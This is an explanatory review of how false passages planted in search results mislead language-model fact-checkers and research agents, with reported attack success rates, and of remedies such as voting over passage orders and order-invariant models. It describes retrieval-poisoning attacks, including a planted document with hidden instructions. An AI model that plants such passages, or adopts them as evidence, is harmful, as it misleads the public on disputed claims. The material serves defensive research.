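A false page on a disputed subject has to outrank honest ones. In laboratory tests, researchers have manipulated systems that use a language model to rank passages. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025), for example, reports success in more than nine lists out of ten, which suggests that outranking honest pages is feasible in such systems. Other studies don't test this step. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes that the search returns at least one of the attacker's pages. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a false page will change the verdict. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that text written purely to be retrieved tends to be incoherent, while planted evidence must also mislead the verifier.

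### Planted evidence in fact-checking tests

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the largest effects on verdicts. They took 100 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets, half of them supported and half refuted, and used a language model to write short false passages arguing for the opposite verdict. They added up to five of these passages per claim to copies of the datasets' document collections. FEVER's collection contains 5.4 million passages.

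With five planted passages per claim, the 11 models tested gave the false verdict an average of 86 per cent of the time when the packet held five passages and 75 per cent when it held ten. The table shows the results on FEVER for two of the models, as percentages of claims.

| Planted passages | Llama-3.3-70B, packet of 5 | Llama-3.3-70B, packet of 10 | GPT-4o, packet of 5 | GPT-4o, packet of 10 |
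|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 58 | 43 | 44 |
| 3 | 56 | 68 | 59 | 59 |
| 4 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 57 |
| 5 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 63 |

A single planted passage was often enough. In the packets of five, the biggest jump came with the fifth planted passage, which could push out the last honest one. In the packets of ten, at least five honest passages always remained, and the fifth planted passage made less difference. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect in question answering, where five planted documents eventually had less influence as the number of honest documents grew.

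Models given the same planted passage can reach different verdicts. Wu and colleagues tested three models on the claim that sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising, giving each a passage about an invented leaked report of stable sea levels. Llama-3.3-70B based its verdict on the invented report. GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but based their verdicts on the genuine evidence.

These success rates may not carry over to a public fact-checking service. The verifiers saw only text, without the publishers and dates that might have exposed a fake. Wu and colleagues chose claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly with genuine evidence, but did not check this for the other models. Some of those models' errors may therefore not have been caused by the planted passages. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a failed attack, so someone who only wants to prevent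 a correct verdict would succeed more often than the table shows.

Searching repeatedly did not protect an agent that wrote its own queries. With five planted passages per claim, it gave the false verdict 88 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. *Fact2Fiction* (2025), an earlier study of such agents, reports that the explanations they publish can help an attacker, although readers need those explanations to check the verdict.

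Newer models aren't reliably safer. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, planted one short passage for each of 300 questions that the systems had answered correctly without it. They compared five ways of writing the passage. The most effective one for GPT-5.5 put the false answer into 69 to 91 per cent of its responses, depending on the dataset. For the much older GPT-4o, the highest rate on any dataset was 67 per cent. These figures may be too high, because they count any response that contains the false answer, even one that rejects it.

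### A place in the packet or a better place?

These experiments varied what the attacker planted and how much of it, so they provide little evidence about the third step. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both entry and position in deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and inserted them into the search results of six combinations of software and model.

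No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7 per cent did when one was included. In a separate test, the false conclusion appeared in 66.2 per cent of reports when the documents were at the front of the search results, 65.5 per cent when they were spread out and 64.5 per cent when they were at the back, so position made a difference of less than two points. How the documents looked mattered more. When they resembled research papers, 61.0 per cent of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 37.5 per cent when they resembled social media posts.

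Han and colleagues' health experiment and Zhou and colleagues' *RAG-Stress* allow a similar comparison, although *RAG-Stress* moved a false answer within a text instead of moving a whole passage. The table shows, in percentage points, the effect of adding false material and the further effect of moving it to a more influential place. For the health experiment, the first is the accuracy lost when the incorrect page was added after the correct one, and the second is the further loss when the incorrect page came first.

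| Experiment | Letting it in | Moving it to a better place |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, six small models | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, seven systems used through APIs | about 20 | about 5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, six agent configurations | 54.7 | 1.7 |

The health experiment is the exception, since position did slightly more damage there than entry. It used small models and packets of only two pages. An attacker may therefore gain the most from order when a small model reads a few passages and answers at once. An agent that searches repeatedly and summarises what it finds has more chances to lose the original ranking, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

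Even a substantial position effect can only help once the material is in the packet:

chance of a false verdict = chance of entering × (chance of success in an ordinary position + gain from a better one)

Suppose a false page enters the packet for 10 per cent of claims and changes the verdict in half of those cases, so it succeeds for 5 per cent of claims. If a better position in the packet raised that half to 60 per cent, the page would succeed for 6 per cent of claims. If its chance of entering the packet doubled instead, it would succeed for 10 per cent.

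An attacker may also have trouble working out which position is better. Some verifiers favour the first passage and others the last, and a reranker can change the order of the packet. In *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), a planted document containing hidden instructions generally did more harm to Mistral-7B in fiftieth place than in first. If a system keeps its passages in search order and its verifier favours the end, the second and third steps conflict, because a page must rank high enough to enter the packet but low enough to come last in it.

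Timing had a much larger effect than rank in the deep research agents. When the false documents arrived before the research began, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted their conclusion, and 85.5 per cent did when the documents arrived just before the agent drew its findings together. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later searches can challenge or displace early material. The agents may also give extra weight to the latest text. However, someone who publishes a web page has little control over when an agent will find it.

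Misleading material can be true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. The agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, and the effect was stronger when these documents appeared later. In *VisualMontage*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that authentic images can also mislead a model through the way someone selects and arranges them.

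### Chatbots and real propaganda

Chatbots did fairly well against falsehoods that governments had actually spread. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had.

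NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with internet access. NPR collected results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three display above their links. NPR then checked whether each AI response opened with an accurate answer or challenged the false premise, whether it analysed the premise or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A response that did all three was rated a debunk, one that did none a complete failure, and anything else "muddled".

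The chatbots debunked the stories in about three-quarters of 180 responses. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports on a separate NewsGuard audit from the same month, in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods at a similar rate, 24 per cent of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 per cent of the time, largely because they often declined to answer.

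To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Bing's failed to debunk most of them, with DuckDuckGo's in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 summaries. The standard also favored search engines, because a page passed if even one relevant link at the bottom didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically.

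Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links. Microsoft's Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with the company.

NPR did not vary the order of the sources, so its experiment can't show whether order contributed to the failures. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the responses where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have misled Claude, or they may be more common on subjects with little reliable coverage.

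A verifier that checks the publisher's name can also be fooled. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

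The NPR result supports the argument that strong models now recognise many known falsehoods, whatever order the evidence comes in. But NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, who found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. When a rumour is new, a model has no fact-check to learn from or retrieve. Wack also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as may well be the case early on.

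Planted passages were also most effective on claims the model couldn't settle without them. On FEVER claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both with and without honest evidence, Wu and colleagues' planted passages produced the false verdict 52 per cent of the time. The rate was 98 per cent on claims where it had answered "not enough information" both times. GPT-4o lacked both prior knowledge and decisive honest evidence on the second group, so the comparison can't show which lack mattered more.

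In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) invented four small internets full of fictional laws, companies and events so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent and GPT-4o's from 27.2 to 3.8 per cent. They did not test lower positions, so they can't separate the effect of the top rank from the effect of the article's presence.

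One question was about the maximum fine under a fictional law. At least four independent articles gave the fine as $2.5 million, and a false one gave it as $8.7 million. GPT-4o opened only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still chose $8.7 million. People who used the same search tool on a sample of 50 questions were right 98 per cent of the time without a false article and 93 per cent with one.

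## What makes a verdict depend less on order?

The best-tested remedy in fact-checking is to run the verifier on several orders of the same evidence and take the most common verdict. In a test on 300 claims, this made the verdicts slightly more accurate. Judging each passage separately can remove the effect of order completely, as can changing the model so that it gets no information about which passage came first. Both methods have drawbacks, and a verdict that doesn't depend on order can still be wrong.

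### Asking twice

The simplest check is to run the verifier twice, the second time with the passages in reverse order, and accept the verdict only if the two runs agree. Otherwise the system abstains or passes the claim to a person.

In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why this is worth doing even with a strong model. They entered a contest in checking scientific claims against tables and figures. Most claims came in a pair of examples, one with the original image, which supported the claim, and one with a tampered copy, which refuted it. When their main method was undecided about a pair, one version of the system showed both images to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked which supported the claim. This version appeared to get 96.9 per cent of the development pairs right.

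The development file always listed the supporting image first, however, so a model that preferred the first image would have scored well. When Bao and colleagues swapped the images, the score fell from 97 to 82 per cent. They kept this version out of their main result. They recommended asking in both orders and committing to an answer only if the two agree, but they report no score for that procedure.

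If their two figures cover the same pairs, they imply that the model was right in both orders on 79 to 82 per cent of the pairs and wrong in both on at most 3 per cent. The recommended procedure would therefore leave 15 to 21 per cent of the pairs undecided and be right on at least 96 per cent of the rest.

Running the model in both orders and keeping only the matching answers would help less where the model makes the same mistake in both. In Han and colleagues' health experiment, the two answers matched on about 81 per cent of the questions, and about 83 per cent of the matching answers were right. Accuracy averaged over both orders was 77 per cent, so the second run would have raised accuracy by six points but left one question in five unanswered.

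Reversing the packet is a weaker test when there are more than two passages. The third of five passages stays third, so reversal can't show whether the verifier overlooks the middle. Random orders can move the middle passage, but the tests in *Maya a1* showed that two random orders still miss many unstable answers.

### Voting over several orders

A vote uses more orders and always returns a verdict. For example, the system shuffles the packet five times, runs the verifier on each version and returns the most common verdict.

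Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and 70 per cent of all orders lead to "refuted". A single run in a random order returns "refuted" 70 per cent of the time. A vote of five returns it whenever at least three of the runs do, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four of the five runs say "refuted". The same calculation for other cases gives this table, in per cent:

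| Orders that lead to the more common verdict | One run | Vote of five | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 68 | 73 |
| 70 | 70 | 84 | 90 |
| 80 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| 90 | 90 | 99 | 99.9 |

Voting works best on claims whose verdicts were already fairly stable. If a claim gets one verdict in 70 per cent of runs and another in the rest, two single runs disagree 42 per cent of the time. Two majority votes of five runs each still disagree 27 per cent of the time, and two votes of nine disagree 18 per cent.

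Voting makes the verifier's usual answer more stable, even when that answer is wrong. If the claim in this calculation is true, "refuted" is a mistake, and the chance of a correct verdict falls from 30 per cent with one run to 16 per cent with five and 10 per cent with nine.

Whether voting raises accuracy therefore depends on the mix of claims. Suppose 80 of 100 claims get the right verdict in 70 per cent of orders, and the other 20 get it in only 30 per cent. Average accuracy is 62 per cent with one run per claim, 70 per cent with a majority vote over five orders and 74 per cent with a vote over nine. Adding more votes cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

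The test on fact-checking comes from the Ostrava group's *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of reaching a verdict on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim had a fixed set of evidence that mixed its gold evidence with items written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters got 186 claims right in a single run, and 196 when it voted over five runs with the evidence in random order, counting a tie as "not enough information".

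That gain of 3.3 points is modest and could be partly chance. A net gain of ten correct verdicts would be significant under McNemar's test only if no more than 20 verdicts had switched between right and wrong. The comparison also can't show that changing the order caused the gain, because five runs in one fixed order might also have evened out some of the variation between runs.

The vote did better than the obvious alternative of using a larger model. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156 claims. The larger models abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

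A system can also require more than a bare majority, such as agreement among at least four of five runs. In the 70 per cent case, it then reaches a verdict 56 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of those verdicts match the more common one.

Only a vote over every possible order removes the effect of order entirely, and that takes 120 runs for five passages and more than 3.6 million for ten. Rotating the passages one place at a time takes far fewer runs. With eight passages, eight runs put each passage in every position once. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) averaged a model's scores over such rotations in an image-finding task. The method worked very well with four images, but its running time grew in proportion to the number of images. Rotation also keeps most passages next to the same neighbours, so it can't average out effects that depend on which passage follows which.

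### One passage at a time

A verifier that receives only one passage per prompt can't be influenced by the order of the passages. It labels each one as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and a program combines the labels with a rule that ignores order, as in the original AVeriTeC system. This takes one call per passage, but the calls are short. Eight calls with one passage each process the same amount of evidence as a single call with all eight passages, whereas a vote over five calls with all eight passages processes it five times.

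Judging each passage separately can fail when a conclusion depends on several passages together. For example, a verifier needs all three passages about Mira and Alder to check that the founder of Acme was born in France. None of them supports the claim alone, so a careful verifier would mark all three as irrelevant or insufficient, and the program would return "not enough information" even though the packet contains a complete proof.

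The program also doesn't compare sources with each other. If the packet contained both the rumour about Paul Pogba and his denial, the program would return "conflicting evidence", although anyone reading both would notice that the denial answers the rumour.

Counting the labels doesn't solve this. The majority vote over single paragraphs on the CONFACT claims almost never came out "yes", and a count gives a story more votes each time another outlet reprints it. Naphade found that repetition also affects models that read a whole group of passages, but counting favors repeated stories by design.

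One compromise is to extract the relevant facts from each passage separately and give them all to a final verifier, much as Singhal and colleagues' system does. The verifier can then connect Mira, Alder and France. But the facts still have to appear in its prompt in some order, and that order can still affect the verdict, though the texts are much shorter.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a more elaborate compromise, which they call a Tribunal:

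1. Two model roles, an Advocate and a Challenger, separately propose findings about the claim, each backed by a quotation from the packet.
2. A program checks that every quotation really appears in the passage it cites.
3. A third role, the Auditor, judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side the proposer used it for.
4. The program admits a finding only if the Auditor's judgement matches the proposer's. It returns "supported" or "refuted" if all the admitted findings point the same way, and "conflicting evidence" if they point both ways and nothing resolves the conflict. With no admitted findings, it abstains.

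All three roles have the whole packet in their prompts, so they can use one passage to interpret another. For the same reason, the order of the passages could still affect them, and the procedure does not guarantee otherwise.

Used alone, the Tribunal was right on 153 to 164 of the 300 claims, depending on which models filled the roles. This was fewer than the single run of the 9-billion-parameter model, mainly because the Tribunal abstained on almost half of the claims. When it did decide, it was right 77 to 81 per cent of the time. It was more useful as a second opinion: when its decisions replaced the small model's verdicts, and the model's verdicts were kept wherever the Tribunal abstained, the total rose from 186 to 195. This used about as many calls as the vote of five and gained almost the same amount.

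A system can also split up the claim instead of the evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which studies why models under-use verdicts such as "conflicting evidence", includes a prompt that breaks a claim into parts and asks whether the evidence on each part supports it, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. Every part is judged against all the evidence, so a chain like the one about Acme stays intact, but the model still reads the passages in a particular order.

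### Models that can't tell the order

The order of the passages affects a transformer's output only through the causal mask and the positional encoding, so a designer can make the output the same for every order by changing both.

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) makes two changes to how a language model processes its prompt. First, every passage starts at the same position, directly after the instructions, so if the instructions occupy positions 1 to 100, each passage starts at 101. Second, the model ignores the other passages when processing each one, but can use all of them when processing the text that follows. The paper proves that the order of the passages then has no effect on the output. The method requires no further training and uses slightly less computation than usual.

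Egressy and Stühmer (2025) explain in *Set-LLM* why both changes are necessary. Suppose one sentence calls Paris great and another calls London awful. If the sentences share position numbers and their words can mix freely, "great" and "awful" occupy the same position, and the model can't tell which city each word describes. Separating the sentences lets the model match each word to the right city.

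Separation has a drawback similar to that of single passages, but milder. The model processes the sentence about Alder without access to the one about Mira and can connect them only in the text that follows. Models also aren't trained on prompts like this. On multiple-choice questions, McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method usually scored within the range that ordinary reordering produces, but in one test with Llama 3 it did as badly as the worst order. With ten documents, they found a "sweet spot" in which the model treats a few groups of documents as unordered but processes the documents within each group in sequence, so the order within a group can matter again.

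*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that keeps the connections between passages, so every passage can draw on every other. For each passage, the model first measures how relevant the others are without using position information, then assigns them positions so that the most relevant are nearest. The original order plays no part in this, so it can't affect the output, as Wang and colleagues proved.

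Wang and colleagues tested PINE on Llama-3-70B with questions for which only one document held the answer. With ten documents, accuracy was 1.2 points higher than in ordinary use, averaged over the positions of that document. With twenty, it was 2.0 points lower. PINE therefore removed the drop in accuracy at the worst positions without improving the average much. It also took about eight times as long as ordinary use with twenty documents, although the code had not been optimised.

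Later work mostly trains models to handle the changed format. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) recovered some of the accuracy that McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method loses. Egressy and Stühmer trained five models with a similar design, and on four sets of multiple-choice questions these matched or beat ordinary versions tested in random orders. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) applied the idea to a model that ranks films and books for recommendation, and its rankings barely changed when the candidates were shuffled. A reranker built this way might give the verifier a more consistent packet. For prompts that include images, *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) combines shared positions and separated items with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

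Using these methods in a fact-checker presents some practical obstacles. Numbering the passages brings the order back, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues note for numbered answer options. AIC CTU's prompt numbers its sources, so it would need other labels, such as the publishers' names. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models at higher numerical precision to keep rounding errors from changing the output. Developers who use a commercial model through an API can't change the mask or the position numbers, because both are inside the model.

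### Training on shuffled evidence

A developer can instead keep the design unchanged and train the model to give the same verdict when the evidence is reordered. This doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, but the finished system needs only one ordinary call to the model.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *CORD* that such training can lower a model's score when the order of the passages is informative. They gave a small model each training question twice, once with the passages in search order and once shuffled, and penalised it for predicting different words. Its score rose from 56.5 to 57.9 on a set of questions without a meaningful search order, but fell from 41.3 to 36.9 on MS MARCO, where a commercial search engine had ranked the passages. The ranking had indicated which passages were likely to be useful, and the training taught the model to ignore it.

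CORD often shuffles only the lower-ranked passages and leaves the top ones in place. This raised the MS MARCO score to 44.7. Most of the improvement came from including shuffled examples in training, which alone raised the score to 44.5, without any penalty for inconsistency.

It is debatable whether a fact-checker should preserve the search order, because a high rank suggests that a passage contains an answer but is a poor guide to which of two contradictory passages is true.

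Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, trained models on the orders that caused errors. For each training question, they ran the model on all 120 orders of five documents and grouped the runs by the model's internal state just before it answered. They sampled one answer from each group instead of generating and checking all 120. Then they trained the model to prefer the correct answer to the wrong ones, or to say "I don't know" if it had always been wrong and no document contained the answer.

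After this training, shuffling the documents lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.4 points on three sets of questions. With ordinary training on correct answers, the drop was 2.3 to 5.7 points. This training also gave higher accuracy when the documents were in their original order.

In a more demanding test on one of these sets, Zhang and colleagues fixed the document with the answer in one position and measured how often rearranging the other four led to a wrong answer. Training reduced this rate from 50.8 to 28.3 per cent when the document with the answer came first, but only from 84.4 to 73.0 per cent when it came last. Some of these may be questions that the model gets wrong in any order, but the rates after training are still far too high to call the model insensitive to order, even though its average accuracy hardly moved.

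### Abstaining when sources conflict

If a system can recognise the claims on which it is likely to be wrong, it can decline to decide them. The health experiment showed that the model's confidence is a poor guide for this, so Han and colleagues combined it with an estimate of risk:

score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × risk

The risk is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong even though the language model gave it more than 70 per cent confidence. A small statistical model, the detector, calculates this risk from the language model's confidence and the embeddings of the question and documents. The system answers only the questions with the highest scores.

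Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.60, and another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10. Their scores are 0.175 and 0.35, so the system prioritizes the less confident answer.

When the incorrect page came first, selecting answers by this score instead of by confidence alone raised accuracy on the answered questions by 3.6 points when the target was to answer 75 per cent of them, by 10.4 points at 50 per cent and by 14.4 points at 25 per cent. The largest gain is the least certain because Han and colleagues tested on a fifth of the 920 questions, and a quarter of those is only about 46 answers per model.

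The bigger problem is that each arrangement of the evidence had its own detector. The detector that produced these gains was trained only on prompts with the incorrect page first. In real use, the incorrect page isn't labelled, so a fact-checker would have no way to select the matching detector. It would need one trained on a mixture of arrangements, and these results don't show how well that would work.

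The detector also needs examples with known answers. Han and colleagues tried to do without these by training it to recognise drops in confidence relative to a prompt with only the correct page. Given one right and one wrong answer, this version ranked them correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the original detector and 65 per cent for confidence alone.

Even a good detector wouldn't make the verdict independent of order, because swapping the pages can still change the system's confidence, its answer and whether it abstains. The detector is only meant to make the system abstain more often when its answer is wrong.

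Leaving the decision to the verifier is simpler but unreliable. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the gold evidence and left only items written for other claims, their single models and the Tribunal still reached a decisive verdict on 7 to 14 per cent of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from prior knowledge, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but nothing in the packet supported them.

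### Putting the best evidence first

If a verifier gives more weight to the first passage, one remedy is to put the best passage there. This needs no extra model calls, but the system has to identify the best passage, which is close to knowing the verdict. Cuconasu and colleagues found that, with real search results, placing top-ranked passages in the favoured positions did no better than shuffling, because misleading passages also rank highly.

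If a system could identify the incorrect page, leaving it out would be better than putting it second. In the health experiment, accuracy was about nine points higher when the page was left out.

Attention sorting, a method from 2023, uses the model's attention to find the best passages. The system runs the model once, measures how much attention each passage receives, moves the passages with the most attention to the end, where many models use them best, and repeats the process. A passage's position can itself attract attention, so the measurement is partly circular. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) tried to subtract that effect so that one round of sorting would be enough, but the correction was insufficient, as its title indicates. A passage that receives a lot of attention may also be persuasive but false.

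Sorting passages by a fixed rule, such as publication date or alphabetical order, makes verdicts repeatable, but each verdict still depends on one arbitrary order. A test that shuffles the search results before they are sorted would miss this dependence, because the same passages would always end up in the same order and the verdict would never flip.

### What each remedy guarantees and costs

| Remedy | Guarantee | Model calls per claim | Tested on fact-checking |
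|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only if two orders agree | Agreement in those two orders only | 2 | Proposed for scientific claims, no score reported |
| Vote over five random orders | None | 5 | Yes, on 300 claims |
| Judge each passage separately | Order has no effect | One per passage | Yes, with weak results on conflicting evidence |
| Tribunal | None | About as many as a vote of five | Yes, on the same 300 claims |
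| Model that can't tell the order | Order has no effect, apart from rounding | 1, but up to eight times slower with PINE | No |
| Training on shuffled evidence | None | 1, after training | No |
| Abstention score | None | 1, plus a small detector | On yes-or-no health questions |
| Best evidence first | None | 1 | No |

Developers who use a commercial model through an API can't change its design, and many can't retrain it, so their main choices are asking twice, voting and separate judgement. Separate judgement suits claims that a single passage can settle. For other claims, a system can save calls by starting with two orders and running three more only if the verdicts differ. In the 70 per cent example, this method returns the more common verdict 82 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a full vote of five, and needs 3.3 calls on average. If two orders disagreed as often as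 in the health experiment, the average would be about 2.6 calls.

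## What does this mean for people who check public claims with AI?

An AI verdict can be a good start to checking a claim, but one run isn't enough to justify publishing a correction. The harm from an unstable verdict depends largely on who sees it next. A fact-checker who opens the sources may catch the mistake, but someone who asks a chatbot on social media usually gets a single answer, often without a link.

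### "Is this true?"

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Wack and Warren (*Fact-check?*, 2026) collected a random tenth of the questions from January and February 2026 that used one of four common phrases. Their sample had 47,899 questions, so people were asking about 8,000 such questions a day. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds.

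Only 30 per cent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Most people who asked therefore couldn't open the evidence or see what order it was in.

These records can't show how many verdicts would have changed with the evidence in a different order. But even if order decided only one verdict in fifty, about 160 verdicts a day would depend on it, assuming Grok answered every question. Wack and Warren's final sample has 36,675 questions about 29,294 posts, so some posts prompted more than one. Comparing Grok's answers about the same post would give a rough idea of its consistency, although its search results may also have changed between questions.

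Different chatbots can give different verdicts on the same post. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and colleagues compared Grok with Perplexity, another AI tool that answers fact-checking questions on X. Their ratings matched on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 per cent one tool rated the post true and the other rated it false. Professional fact-checkers also disagree. Wack and Warren cite newer results from the same team, in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok's ratings matched a fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

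Disagreement alone doesn't make a verdict worthless, because two fact-checkers who disagree can compare their reasons, and one may persuade the other. But when an AI's verdict changes only because two passages swapped places, the evidence gives no new reason for the change.

X also has Community Notes, a slower system in which volunteers write short corrections and rate one another's work. A note appeared on only 3.3 per cent of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, typically about seven hours after the first question to Grok. Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study that found fewer notes, ratings and contributors in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from the earlier trend.

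### AI-written notes and newsrooms

AI accounts now also write many of the notes. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), they wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and their notes qualified for display more than twice as often as those by people. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), X has also started a feature in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers refine it.

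People still decide which notes appear, because a note becomes visible only if contributors with different rating histories find it helpful. This guards against poor notes, but less well against unstable ones, because raters don't see what the same AI would have written with its sources in another order.

Professional fact-checkers mostly use AI in a supporting role. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* is based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, who reported using AI to transcribe and summarise material, gather evidence and find earlier fact-checks. Many said AI should not publish notes without human oversight. At Full Fact, journalists write all the articles and colleagues review them, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact-checking with AI*.

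This kind of review takes time, and many fact-checking organisations are short of money. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 45.3 per cent reported lower revenue in 2025, and only 22.6 per cent called their finances sustainable. Under that pressure, they may be tempted to open fewer of the sources behind an AI verdict.

### Claims less than a day old

Most tests of automated fact-checking use old claims, but journalists often have to check new ones. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested RealTiCheck on both kinds of claim. The system searches the web and decides whether the evidence supports a claim. On existing datasets, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Limiting the evidence to mainstream news improved the score by 5.9 per cent, limiting it to relevant documents by 14.7 per cent, and doing both by 19.1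 per cent.

They then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old, and compared RealTiCheck's verdicts with the fact-checkers'. At its most balanced setting, the system had an F1 score of 0.83 for supported claims. On claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, the score was 0.87. Some of its apparent errors on the other claims may therefore be matters of judgement.

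RealTiCheck calls a claim supported when the share of evidence supporting it reaches a set threshold. The balanced setting is 25 per cent. At 75 per cent, 88 per cent of the system's "supported" verdicts matched the fact-checkers' judgements. Arya and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the situation, for example to avoid false positives in routine work or to miss as little as possible during a major event.

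This flexibility is useful, but it gives users another setting to ask about. A claim supported by four of ten articles passes a threshold of 25 per cent but fails one of 75 per cent, even though the articles and their order are the same. The four articles could also be copies of one report, which is a risk with any count of articles.

Publishing a fact-check doesn't always correct what chatbots say. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and misleading images, before and after publishing its articles, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. One fake picture showed people forming a human chain around a power plant in Iran, and Grok called it genuine both before and after Full Fact's article. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept describing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Five of the six entries in Full Fact's list of later errors repeat an earlier mistake.

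The chatbots could also make different mistakes about the same item. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called it an old video.

The count of errors doesn't give an error rate, and many of the errors involved recognising pictures and videos rather than weighing written evidence. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of evidence order. A repeated error could mean that the search missed Full Fact's article or that the model ignored it. The chatbots did better in NPR's test, which used written questions about stories that NewsGuard had already checked.

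Full Fact's list distinguishes three versions of Gemini but identifies ChatGPT and Grok only by name. If someone repeated the questions with ChatGPT or Grok and got different answers, it would be hard to tell whether the company had changed the model or the answers vary from run to run.

### Do people trust the verdict?

People seem to trust AI fact-checkers about as much as human ones. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, divided 291 American adults among six versions of an experiment. The participants saw headlines in imitation social media posts, with a warning from either an AI or human fact-checkers. The warning cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation.

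*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants trusted AI for being objective and precise but distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and that these beliefs roughly cancelled out. Participants thought AI was better at spotting warning signs in a text and people were better at comparing sources. They also preferred some explanation to none. They understood explanations based on evidence better than those based on wording, but evidence-based explanations were also more likely to make them think that a machine lacks judgement.

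With only about 48 people in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust. It also didn't test whether people can notice a wrong verdict. Still, if people trust AI because they think a machine is objective, they probably don't expect its verdict to depend on which article came first.

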